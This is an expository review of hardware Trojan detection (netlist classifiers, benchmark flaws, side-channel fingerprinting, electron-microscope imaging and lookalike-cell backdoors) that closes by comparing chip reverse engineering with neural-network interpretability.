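Researchers can train a classifier on gates already labelled as malicious or clean, instead of writing down what a Trojan looks like. Real chips offer few if any confirmed examples, so researchers make their own. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of circuits with deliberately inserted Trojans for comparing detectors. This set, Trust-Hub, became the standard. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024) points out that the accuracy of a learned detector depends entirely on its training data, which in most cases comes from Trust-Hub.

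Trust-Hub often contains several versions of the same host circuit, each with a different Trojan. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much this affects published scores. Their 16 netlists together contained 49,124 gates, of which 340 (0.69%) belonged to Trojans. The netlists came from five families of host circuit. One was a serial interface called RS232, and the other four were from ISCAS-89, a benchmark set whose circuits contain flip-flops, unlike those of ISCAS-85.

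They described each gate with 36 numbers:

- Thirteen describe the gate's surroundings, such as how many wires enter it and how far it is from the nearest flip-flop.
- Sixteen record the gate's type.
- Seven describe its activity in a simulation with random inputs, such as how often its output changes.

They then trained several standard classifiers on these numbers, including a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and *XGBoost*, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Between runs, they changed only which gates they held back for testing.

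A classifier that called every gate clean would be right 99.3% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here. *Recall* is the share of Trojan gates that the classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged gates that really belong to a Trojan. The F1 score combines them:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

It is high only if both are high. The results were:

| Gates held back for testing | Random forest F1 | XGBoost F1 | XGBoost recall | XGBoost false-positive rate |
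|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all gates | 0.914 | 0.946 | 93.7% | 0.11% |
| One whole netlist | 0.636 | 0.732 | 72.8% | 0.24% |
| One whole host family | 0.460 | 0.464 | 54.9% | 0.74% |

XGBoost's nearly perfect result in the first row comes from a test that holds back a random tenth of the gates, so the classifier has already trained on roughly nine-tenths of the gates in the Trojan it has to find. Holding back a whole netlist prevents this, but the training set still contains other netlists from the same family. In the four families with more than one netlist, 46,626 of the 46,628 clean gates have the same name as a gate in another netlist of their family.

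The classifiers didn't see the names, but most of a gate's surroundings also stay the same when a Trojan is added elsewhere in the circuit. A classifier can therefore recognise clean gates it has seen in a sibling circuit and flag the rest as suspicious, without having learned much about Trojans. Withholding the whole family from training removes this shortcut.

The middle row may still be the right test for a company checking a new version of a chip it already knows, but the bottom row is more relevant for an unfamiliar chip. The bottom row is an average over families with very different results. The three classifiers found 92% to 100% of the Trojan gates in one withheld family and 11% to 20% in another.

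Xiao and colleagues also tried each group of features separately. The seven activity measures did poorly in every test, with an F1 of at most 0.226 in the easiest and 0.064 in the hardest. This is some evidence against the idea that rare activity reveals a Trojan, though it doesn't directly test UCI or FANCI, which measure activity differently.

Xiao and colleagues warn against generalising from five families. Both tree-based classifiers scored lower in all five, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all five would go the same way by chance one time in 16. The netlists also used a single cell library and were far smaller than industrial designs. The study supports the narrower conclusion that sibling circuits can make a detector look better than it is.

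### Trojans that cannot be triggered

Trust-Hub has other problems. In *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, Krieg (2023) examined 83 of Trust-Hub's 106 designs. He checked whether each design works as documented, does harm that an attacker could deliberately trigger, would stay hidden during design and testing, and keeps its malicious part after synthesis. Only three designs met all four criteria.

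One of the failures is an AES circuit designed to start leaking its key after four particular 128-bit inputs arrive in order. The trigger works as intended in RTL simulation, but in the synthesised version it switches on as soon as the reset ends, because the code produces the wrong kind of storage element. The leak also depends on an extra output that the buyer would have to notice and connect.

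Many of the gate-level designs have triggers that probably can't fire. Krieg used a SAT solver to look for values that would set them off, and in almost all cases it found none. A trigger that is always 0 does no harm, and UCI would flag it whatever the tests were, because no test could activate it. Flagging it is therefore little evidence that UCI would find a Trojan that works.

Krieg's standards are strict. A design could fail because it came with extra files, which would matter to somebody reading the RTL but not to a program that analyses gates. But his criticism still applies to much of the evidence above. He examined every gate-level design in four of the five families that Xiao and colleagues used and counted none of them as an effective Trojan. According to his survey of earlier evaluations, the FANCI and VeriTrust teams had also tested their detectors on designs from these families.

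He also found wiring mistakes, such as trigger gates with both inputs connected to the same signal. A classifier might learn to recognise a benchmark's mistakes instead of its Trojans. Xiao and colleagues found a similar clue in their data, where all 30 half adders belonged to a single Trojan, so a half adder always indicated malicious logic. Removing this feature changed F1 by at most 0.016, so it can't explain their results, but other clues of this kind may be harder to notice.

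### How many alarms would be false?

A real Trojan might be a much smaller share of its chip than the ones in Trust-Hub. As an illustration, take a chip with 10 million gates, of which 100 are malicious, and suppose XGBoost performs as well on it as it did on the withheld families:

```
true alarms:  100 × 54.9%        = about 55
false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.74%  = about 74,000
```

About one alarm in 1,350 would be real. Checking them all at a minute each would take an analyst more than 1,200 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1,300 times lower.

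A clean chip of the same size would also produce about 74,000 alarms. The extra 55 would be far too few to show that the chip contained a Trojan, because the false-positive rate varies between circuits by much more than that.

The two rates behind these figures are averages over five families of small circuits, and nobody measured them on a chip this size, so the figures aren't a forecast. The user can also raise the classifier's threshold, which reduces both kinds of alarm. Looking for groups of flagged gates that are connected to each other might also help, because a Trojan's gates are wired together, but only if the false alarms are scattered. They may not be, since a block of unusual but legitimate logic could set off many at once.

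Functional tests miss some Trojans, but *Hiding in Plain Sight* notes that they never produce a false positive. If a test makes the circuit do something wrong, the fault is real, even if nobody put it there on purpose.

### Netlists with millions of connections

Popryho and colleagues tested three graph-based detectors on much larger designs. The smallest had 30,000 nodes and 184,000 connections, and the largest had 1.78 million nodes and 9.68 million connections. They trained the detectors on Trust-Hub and then ran them on netlists to which they had added harmless patterns that resembled Trojans.

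HW2VEC, which uses a graph neural network, couldn't process the four largest designs. In the smallest, it detected rarely active logic but gave the wrong location. From the second design onwards, it was no better than chance at identifying the rarest 1% of wires.

The other two detectors, Netwise and NetVGE, could process all the designs. Netwise became less sensitive on the four largest. NetVGE did best, with an accuracy of 49% to 70%. Both flagged some of the affected logic, but neither located the exact trigger.

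Popryho and colleagues blame the structure of the detectors as well as the small training circuits. A graph neural network needs many steps to link a trigger to a distant payload, and the number of gates involved grows quickly with each step until the computer runs out of memory. Cutting the netlist into pieces saves memory but may separate the trigger from its payload. For a similar reason, LOCA's results depended on where the cuts were made.

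This is useful evidence that success on small benchmarks doesn't carry over, but it has limits. The designs were industrial in size but open-source rather than commercial. The patterns did no harm, so a detector that ignored them wasn't missing a working Trojan. Two of the three detectors came from the same research group as the test, though this makes it less likely that the test was designed to make them look bad. The paper doesn't give a false-positive rate for any detector, so we can't repeat the base-rate calculation with its results.

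### Searching for ten known Trojans

Detection works much better when the analyst knows what to look for. A 2025 contest at ICCAD, organised by the chip-design software company Cadence, gave entrants the RTL of ten types of Trojan and asked them to find these in flat netlists. The hidden test set had 40 netlists with a Trojan and 20 without. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes LoRD, a program with a hand-written search rule for each type, except that two similar types share a rule.

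One of these Trojans leaks a secret key by mixing it with pseudo-random bits from a chain of flip-flops that feeds back into itself. LoRD's rule searches for the longest such chain, follows the feedback, and checks whether the last flip-flops lead to XOR gates, which do the mixing. Synthesis changes the individual gates, but the chain and its connections remain recognisable. DANA relied on a similar property when it grouped flip-flops by their connections.

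Nader Tehrani and colleagues compared LoRD with the average of the contest's five best teams and with a detector of their own based on BERT, the language model behind ReBERT:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean netlists identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRD | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.957 | 95% |
| Top five teams | 0.861 | 0.915 | 0.886 | 70% |
| BERT | 0.204 | 0.831 | 0.254 | Not tested |

LoRD took less than a minute to process all 60 netlists. BERT found most of the Trojan gates, but about four in five of the gates it flagged were clean. Nader Tehrani and colleagues suspect that some earlier language-model detectors reported high accuracy because their validation was restricted, and cite Krieg's criticism of Trust-Hub.

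The comparison doesn't show that hand-written rules are generally better than language models. This BERT had only about 25 million parameters and learned from 30 netlists. Its input for each gate covered only six levels of the logic before it, so it could miss a long chain. LOCA's agents are far more capable and could check their work with other programs. Nader Tehrani and colleagues also removed all signal names from BERT's input, while several of LoRD's rules use names such as `n7[3]` to tell which wires belong to the same word. An analyst with a netlist rebuilt from photographs would have to recover the words before using these rules.

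LoRD resembles antivirus software that searches for known threats. It allows for some variation, such as different constants or word sizes, but an attacker could choose a Trojan unlike the ten types that entrants had seen. The test wouldn't reveal this weakness, because every Trojan in it was one of those ten types.

### Accounting for every gate

To find a Trojan of an unknown type, an analyst can try to explain what the whole circuit does and then investigate any parts that don't fit that explanation. *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering Tool Set for Functionality Recovery* (2016) takes this approach. It describes existing reverse-engineering tools as inadequate for detecting malicious logic. To make malicious logic easier to find, it offers new tools that recover control logic and follow data through the circuit.

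This approach doesn't depend on the Trojan being rarely active or having a familiar shape, but the explanation has to cover almost every gate. After months of work on the iPhone chip, Klix and colleagues still had 926 gates they could not assign to any structure. The Trojans in Xiao's 16 netlists average about 21 gates each, so 926 gates would be enough for more than 40 Trojans of that size.

Identifying the structure a gate belongs to isn't enough to find a Trojan either. A trigger can be an ordinary comparator, and its payload may be a single AND gate on a reset wire. A program could label both and prove the labels correct, but the analyst would still have to work out why the design compares those particular values. Without a specification, that may be impossible to determine from the netlist.

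## Can a Trojan be found by measuring or imaging the chip?

A Trojan added at the foundry isn't in the designer's netlist, so testers have to examine the manufactured chip. They can run the chip and measure a *side channel*, a physical quantity such as power draw or delay that reveals something about what happens inside it. They can also open the chip and photograph it. Either way, they usually need a *golden reference*, a chip or design that they know is clean.

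### A fingerprint from a few sacrificed chips

*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) proposed taking the reference from the suspect batch itself. The tester picks a few chips, runs the same tests on each and records their power draw over time. The tester then strips these chips layer by layer, destroying them, and compares each layer with the original design. If the chips are clean, their recordings show what normal power consumption looks like. The tester can then check the rest of the batch against these recordings without opening another chip.

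Clean chips don't all draw the same power, because no factory can make every transistor identical. Engineers call these differences *process variation*. A measurement therefore combines several things:

```
measured power = power of the clean design + process variation
                 + measurement noise + power of the Trojan, if any
```

Averaging repeated measurements removes most of the measurement noise, but not process variation, which is a permanent property of the chip. *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a University of New Mexico lecture, describes the problem as detecting a Trojan signal hidden in this variation.

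Suppose a tester records the power at two moments during a test:

| Chip | First moment | Second moment |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 50 |
| Clean | 110 | 55 |
| Clean | 90 | 45 |
| Suspect | 100 | 52 |

Both of the suspect chip's readings fall within the clean range, but in every clean chip the first reading is twice the second. Subtracting twice the second reading from the first gives 0 for every clean chip and −4 for the suspect chip.

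Real recordings contain many more readings, and clean chips don't follow such a simple rule. Agrawal's team used a statistical technique called the Karhunen-Loève expansion to separate the combinations of readings that vary a lot among clean chips from those that hardly vary. The tester looks for Trojans in the second group, where even a small one can stand out unless its power use follows the same pattern as the process variation.

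The team tested this in simulation, on circuits for AES and RSA encryption. Some Trojans counted clock ticks and others waited for a particular value. The team simulated process variation of ±2%, ±5% and ±7.5%. The smallest Trojan took up 0.01% of the circuit. The UNM lecture gives 10% for the largest, while *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008) gives 1.4% for the RSA circuits. Agrawal and colleagues reported that they could detect Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. They expected that finding even smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to chip design.

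The method combines destructive testing with measurement because an attacker may not alter every chip. If 1% of a batch contained a Trojan, a tester who opened ten chips at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding one. Measuring the other chips could still expose the altered ones. If the whole batch contained the Trojan, opening the first chip should reveal it. Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine, in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, assume that attackers always alter whole production lots. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Referencing*, reject purely destructive testing because they think an attacker might alter only a few chips.

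### Timing the signals

A few extra gates barely change a chip's total power, but they can noticeably slow a signal that passes through them. Jin and Makris therefore measured delays. They simulated a DES cipher about as large as 3,147 NAND gates and applied 163 test patterns. Timing each of its 64 outputs under each pattern gave 10,432 delays per chip.

For each output, they reduced the 163 delays to three numbers, so each chip became a point in three-dimensional space. They drew the smallest convex shape that contained the points for 990 clean chips. A chip counted as suspicious if its point fell well outside the shape for any of the 64 outputs.

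With process variation of ±7.5%, the method detected every chip with a comparator Trojan, which was only the size of four NAND gates, or 0.13% of the circuit. It detected only 36% of the chips with a counter Trojan six times that size. The comparator's payload put an extra XOR gate in a signal's path, whereas the counter only read a signal, slowing it slightly by adding load to the wire. How a Trojan connects to the circuit can therefore affect detection more than its size does.

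Jin and Makris don't report how many clean chips their test would flag. A clean chip has to pass all 64 checks, so even a small error rate per check could cause the test to flag many clean chips. If each check had an independent 1% chance of failing a clean chip, 47% of clean chips would fail at least one.

### When clean chips differ by more than the Trojan

Du and colleagues express the problem as a ratio:

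```
sensitivity = extra current from the Trojan
              --------------------------------------------
              change in current caused by process variation
```

The smallest Trojan in the tests by Agrawal's team was 0.01% of the chip's size, and the largest variation was 7.5%. If the Trojan draws current in proportion to its size and the variation shifts the whole chip's current by 7.5%, the Trojan's current is about 1/750 of that shift. The Trojan that disabled memory protection in the Leon3 processor increased the processor's gate count by roughly 0.05%, which gives a ratio of about 1/140. The ratio may be even smaller for a dormant Trojan, because gates that don't switch draw much less current.

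These ratios assume that every gate on the chip varies in the same direction. If 10,000 similar gates each varied independently by about 7.5%, most of the differences would cancel and the total would vary by only about 0.075%, which is still more than seven times the current of the smallest Trojan. Real chips have both kinds of variation, and the shared variation does not cancel.

Du and colleagues cancel the shared part by comparing different regions of the same chip. They choose test inputs that activate one region while keeping the rest as inactive as possible, and measure the current for each region in turn. Suppose a clean chip's adder draws 80 units and its subtractor draws 100. The relative difference is (100 − 80) / 100 = 0.20. On a chip that draws 20% more everywhere, the readings are 96 and 120, and the relative difference is still 0.20. If a Trojan raises the subtractor's reading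 from 100 to 102 while the adder's stays at 80, the relative difference becomes 0.216. Comparing every pair of regions shows which one draws an unexpected amount of current relative to the others, and the tester can then divide that region further.

In simulations where the voltage at which transistors switch on varied by up to ±20%, this method detected about 94% of altered arithmetic units, with 0.9% false alarms, and about 93% of altered digital filters, with 2.3% false alarms. The Trojans took up less than 0.01% of each circuit. These error rates would be tolerable if an attacker had altered the whole batch, because nearly every chip would fail the test, compared with about one or two in a hundred unaltered chips.

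Du and colleagues also loaded a processor into ten real FPGAs and added a Trojan to two of them. The method identified both and traced the Trojan to the subtractor. But they set the limits using all eight clean chips and then tested two of those chips, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often the method raises false alarms.

### Catching a Trojan that stays dormant

A Trojan can affect these measurements before its payload takes effect, because its trigger has to take signals from the circuit. Du and colleagues choose inputs that are likely to switch parts of a trigger. But in one simulation, only one of two tests of the subtractor activated the Trojan, so a tester who ran only the other would have missed it.

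Testers can also measure the current that leaks through transistors when nothing switches. The UNM lecture describes a 2010 experiment by Aarestad and colleagues on 45 manufactured chips, each with 4,000 places where a transistor could imitate a Trojan by drawing extra current. They measured the current at four points on each chip and detected more of the imitation Trojans after correcting for differences in the power wiring. The extra current ranged from 8 to 62 microamps. A single gate typically leaks a few thousandths of a microamp, so even the weakest imitation probably drew as much current as hundreds of gates leak.

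Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, transmit a radio signal at the chip and measure the reflection. Switching inside the chip changes its electrical impedance, which alters the reflection. A Trojan's added gates and wires also change the impedance, even if its payload never fires. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a sensor inside the chip that measures impedance. Its experiment took 500 measurements each of a clean AES circuit and one with a Trojan, plus a second set from the clean circuit as a control. Both circuits ran in the same part of an FPGA, which removes much of the variation a tester would face when comparing separately manufactured chips.

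Researchers are still working on how to detect dormant Trojans. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) says that an active Trojan should cause a pronounced change in power, while a dormant one may leave a subtle trace that process variation can mask. *PATCH-FFT* (2026) looks for dormant Trojans in the frequencies that make up a signal.

### Doing without a golden chip

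A tester who has no clean chips to measure can compare the suspect chips with a simulation of the trusted design. The UNM lecture describes a method by Ismari and colleagues (2016) that averages each path's delay over many chips and compares the result with a simulation. Random differences between chips cancel out in the average, but a Trojan in every chip slows the same path each time. The method would work less well if the attacker had altered only a few chips.

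Electromagnetic measurements can focus on a small part of a chip, because the tester can hold a probe over it. According to *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), most of these methods still need golden reference data or labelled examples. The paper's method instead sorts measurements into statistical groups and looks for anomalies in how they cluster. This makes sense for a Trojan that switches on during the measurements, since the chip then behaves in two different ways. If the trigger never fires, there may be only one group.

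A Trojan that is always on poses the opposite problem, because the chip never behaves normally. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) and *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026) address this case. A method without a golden chip must still rely on assumptions about what a clean chip's signals look like, just as netlist detectors rely on assumptions about clean logic.

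### Photographing every cell

Process variation barely affects imaging, because a gate either has the right shape or it doesn't. In *Red team vs. blue team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested how well imaging works on four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. A smaller number means smaller components.

Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and the design files. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos changed the design files instead. The rest of the team looked for places where the chips differed from the files, without knowing what he had changed or where.

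They prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, which contain the *standard cells*, the ready-made gates and flip-flops from the process's cell library. Software aligned the images with the design files and compared them cell by cell. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) reports these results:

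| Process | Changes missed |
|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 |
| 65 nm | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0 |
| 28 nm | 3 |

Overall, the team found 37 of the 40 changes. The software also flagged about 500 unchanged cells out of more than 1.5 million, most of them on the 28 nm chip. This is a false-positive rate of about 0.03%, compared with 0.74% for the XGBoost netlist detector on unfamiliar circuits. Only about one in 15 flagged cells had actually been changed, but there were few enough for a person to check by eye.

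At 28 nm, a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. Becker, one of the researchers, suggested that it would help to work in a clean room with a microscope made for imaging chips. That would add to the cost of a method that already needs expensive equipment and long hours of skilled work. Factories had introduced the 28 nm process, the smallest in the test, by about 2010, so it was far from new in 2023.

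Non-destructive imaging would let a tester check every chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that X-ray methods with enough detail have so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and that other methods, such as infrared imaging, have limited resolution.

### Different gates that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to test whether better microscopes would solve the problem at 28 nm. They located the *vias*, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots in each cell, and averaged their positions over many copies of the same cell to reduce noise. They found every change at all four processes. They also had fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one, where their software often misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias.

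But the original test swapped cells without searching for the best lookalikes. Dorschel and colleagues compared all cells that have the same width but different functions, and found nearly or completely indistinguishable pairs in every library. Most of these pairs differ by a logical inversion. An XOR gate can look like an XNOR gate, an inverter like a buffer (which passes its input through unchanged), and a cell that always outputs 0 like one that always outputs 1. The smallest process had the most lookalikes. They concluded that the problem lies largely in the cell libraries, so sharper images of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

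An attacker at the foundry can use these pairs to change a circuit without adding a gate or altering a wire. Dorschel and colleagues used them to build a backdoor in the Ibex processor that gives a program more privileges than it should have, and this kind of inspection would not reveal it. Gate camouflaging has a similar effect, but these pairs are already in the standard library and help the attacker.

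A swapped gate gives the wrong output whenever it operates, so the attacker has to put it where tests won't expose the error. Dorschel and colleagues expect their backdoor to be very hard to detect with functional tests or power measurements, but they did not check. Microscopy that reveals the dopants in the silicon could distinguish some pairs of lookalike cells, but imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive. A cheaper defence is for designers to avoid lookalike cells, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on the chip's area or speed.

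### Comparing with a trusted design

Measuring and imaging have different strengths:

| | Measuring a side channel | Imaging the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Golden reference | Usually clean chips, sometimes a simulation | A trusted layout |
| Destruction of samples | Only the chips that confirm the reference | Every chip inspected, at useful resolution |
| Locating the change | At best a region of the chip | The individual cell |
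| Dormant logic | Only if its effect exceeds the variation | Yes, unless the altered cell looks right |
| Modern processes | Cheap per chip, but variation grows and each gate matters less | Expensive, with more lookalike cells and imaging errors |

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) recommends external measurements for screening because they are faster than detailed imaging and work on chips from different suppliers, although they are worse at locating a Trojan and may need more samples to keep false alarms down. A company could measure every chip and open only the suspicious ones, but this would miss a Trojan too small to affect the measurements and present in too few chips to turn up in a random sample.

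Comparing a chip with a trusted layout doesn't require understanding the circuit. Puschner's team found 37 changes by matching shapes, without working out what any of the cells did. An owner with a clean earlier copy of a neural network can likewise detect changes by comparing the two versions.

The shortcut fails if the reference design already contains a Trojan. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design is clean, which excludes Trojans introduced by disloyal employees, compromised design tools or suppliers' blocks. Suppose a company buys an AES block that contains the Florida team's Trojan and sends the complete design to an honest foundry. Every cell on the chip will match the layout. If the company measures a few chips to make a power fingerprint, then destroys them to check them against the layout, they will match, and the fingerprint will include the Trojan's power consumption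 as normal.

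## What structure does a chip have that a neural network lacks?

Engineers give a chip a modular structure that is lost in a flat netlist, but a trained neural network may never have had one. Before synthesis, the engineers divide the chip into modules, decide how wide each word should be and name the signals. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a network's developers design only the training process, which produces the network's abilities.

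Reverse engineers rely heavily on guessing what the original designer would have done. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yona recommends thinking like the programmer who wrote the code and asking which of several possible methods that person would have picked. Netlist tools have similar guesses built in when they look for 32 copies of a bit slice or compare a block with a library adder. Researchers can also score a tool against the designer's version, such as the signal names used to test DANA, but a neural network has no original names to compare with.

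### Merged modules and ready-made parts

The contrast isn't absolute. Synthesis permanently removes some of a chip's structure, because a single gate can end up serving both an adder and the comparator next to it. Networks also have some components that people chose. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, several *attention heads* copy information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons then processes each position separately. Some models also divide a layer's neurons into *experts* and use only a few experts for any one piece of text.

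A neural network's attention heads and neurons are more like the cells of an FPGA than the modules of a chip design. The manufacturer lays out the cells before anyone knows what the circuit will do, and an adder may be spread over many of them. Engineers likewise fix the number of heads and neurons before training, without assigning a job to any of them. Sharkey and colleagues report that individual neurons and attention heads are often *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

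One reason features might line up with neurons, according to Olah, is that each neuron applies a fixed function to its own weighted sum of inputs, which makes a single neuron a convenient place to put a feature. He compares this to a processor whose instructions work on bytes, which encourages programs to keep one thing in each byte. Polysemantic neurons don't fit this pattern.

### Gates, copies and cones

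A two-input gate can compute only 16 functions, so a program can check exactly whether two gates do the same thing. A neural network's weights can each take a huge number of values. If one neuron has weights of 0.31 and −0.52 and another has 0.29 and −0.55, somebody has to decide whether to count them as copies. Bit-slice matching needs exact matches, so it has no direct equivalent in a neural network.

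Networks do contain one kind of exact repetition, since a transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text. But engineers impose this, and it applies to the whole layer. Declaring a wide register in a chip's design repeats the same circuit for each bit, but nothing makes training repeat a useful piece within a layer.

Flip-flops divide a chip's logic into cones, many of them small. The cone for one bit of `q` has three inputs. Layers also divide a network into steps, but in an ordinary *dense* network, where nearly all the weights are nonzero, each neuron takes as input every value that reaches its layer. If 2,000 values reach the layer, every neuron's cone has the same 2,000 inputs. DANA groups flip-flops that receive data from the same registers. The same rule would put all the neurons in a dense layer into one group.

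An analyst with a chip may also have a datasheet that mentions a 256-bit key or a display controller. A language model's developers can say what they trained it to do, such as predict the next word, but this doesn't determine how the network does it. Even a precisely defined task can have a surprising solution. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which results wrap round like the hours on a clock. Its method was based on Fourier transforms, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

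The idea is to treat each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. A network can combine the two angles *A* and *B* by multiplying and subtracting:

```
cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B - sin A × sin B
```

There is no carry anywhere in this calculation, so a search for the usual kind of adder would find nothing.

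### More features than neurons

Superposition is probably the largest difference. Suppose a layer has two neurons but the task calls for three features, A, B and C. The network can represent each feature by a pair of neuron values, chosen so that the three pairs point in directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

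A later neuron can read a feature by multiplying each of the two values by the matching number in that feature's row and adding the results. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Many networks replace negative sums with 0, so only A's reading remains. If A and B are both present, their rows add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the reading for each is only 0.5. If all three are present, their rows cancel out and every reading is 0.

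The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. An analyst who studied only the first neuron would find that all three features affect it.

Chips can also represent more states than they have flip-flops. Two flip-flops can encode four states, with neither flip-flop standing for any one state. But a state machine is in exactly one state at a time, so the two bits always identify the state. In a neural network, features in superposition can be present together and interfere with one another, and the analyst doesn't know in advance how many there are.

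In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe the hypothesis that a dense network approximates a much larger network with few connections, in which the features would be separate. If that is right, a trained network does have a tidy structure behind it, but nobody wrote that structure down, and the weights reproduce it only roughly.

### Where the network is easier

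Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends testing neuroscience methods on artificial networks, partly because a researcher can record every unit at once, change any connection or activity, and intervene during training. Klix and colleagues needed extra hardware and their own simulator to get comparable access to the iPhone chip.

Networks also have gradients. A network's output changes smoothly with its weights and internal values, so one backward calculation through the network can estimate how much a small change to each would affect the output. A chip's logic has no such gradient, because flipping a gate's input either changes the output or doesn't. A network's developers may also have its training data and saved copies from earlier in training, whereas a netlist contains no record of earlier versions of the design.

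### A circuit without a designer

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson produced a circuit that is in some ways halfway between a chip and a trained network. It ran on a real FPGA, but nobody designed it. Thompson wanted it to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). He started with 50 random 1,800-bit strings, each of which configured a 10-by-10 corner of the chip. A computer loaded each string, played the tones and scored the result. It then bred a new set, mostly from the better strings, with small random changes.

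After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. The task was hard because the circuit had no clock or other parts for timing the tones. Each cell reacts within five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

The finished circuit had many feedback loops and no evident modules. This did not surprise Thompson, since nothing in the process favoured modules. He then fixed as many cells as he could at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left 32 cells that mattered. Several of these had no connected path to the output, so a netlist analyst would have deleted them as redundant. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

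Analysts later explained much of the circuit. They drew the cells as ordinary logic gates and divided the drawing into three parts. While the input is 1, all three parts settle and stop changing. When the input drops to 0, the first part starts to oscillate. The oscillation begins differently after a long pulse than after a short one, and the other two parts turn that beginning into a steady output within about 200 nanoseconds. The analysts also found that the unconnected cells lie along the paths of signals whose delays are critical.

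They detected no activity in the circuit during a pulse and could not explain how it retains the pulse's length. A simulation of the gates didn't reproduce the behaviour, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They could still conclude that faults that build up over a long time are very unlikely, because every pulse returns the gates to the same fixed state.

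The unexplained part of Thompson's circuit depended on the chip's physics, which a netlist doesn't describe. When he moved the configuration to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. A neural network doesn't have this problem, because its weights and architecture are enough to reproduce its behaviour on another computer, apart from small rounding differences. The circuit is more useful as evidence about analysing a system without modules. Analysts made progress even though there was no designer's plan to recover, but understanding just 32 cells took a great deal of work.

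### A processor studied like a brain

The processor that Jonas and Kording studied does have modules, and engineers know where they are. Besides disabling its transistors one by one, they tried several other standard neuroscience methods while the simulated chip loaded the same three games:

- They grouped transistors by their wiring. One group contained transistors that store state, and another controlled how three registers connect to a shared data line.
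- They compared how often transistors switched with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting it.
- They averaged the activity in different regions and found rhythms like those in brain recordings. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- They tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. This correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in one game it missed the link in the other direction.
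- They reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

Jonas and Kording could recognise the processor's clock signal only because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare with the patterns they found. They concluded that their methods found real structure but did not explain how the processor computes.

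Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this proved. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that some audience members at an early presentation accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, that they evolved instead of being designed, and that they don't separate software from hardware as a processor does. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory largely agreed with Jonas and Kording that current methods may never explain how the brain computes.

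Sejnowski's point about software seriously weakens the experiment with disabled transistors. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, not in the processor, so no transistor could be devoted to them. A neural network's learned behaviour is in its weights, and some of its parts could be specific to one behaviour. The 6502 experiment therefore doesn't show that switching off parts of a network must mislead researchers.

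The result about brightness applies better to neural networks, because researchers have found something similar in them. Lindsay cites several studies in which neurons that responded strongly to one kind of input mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would have expected.

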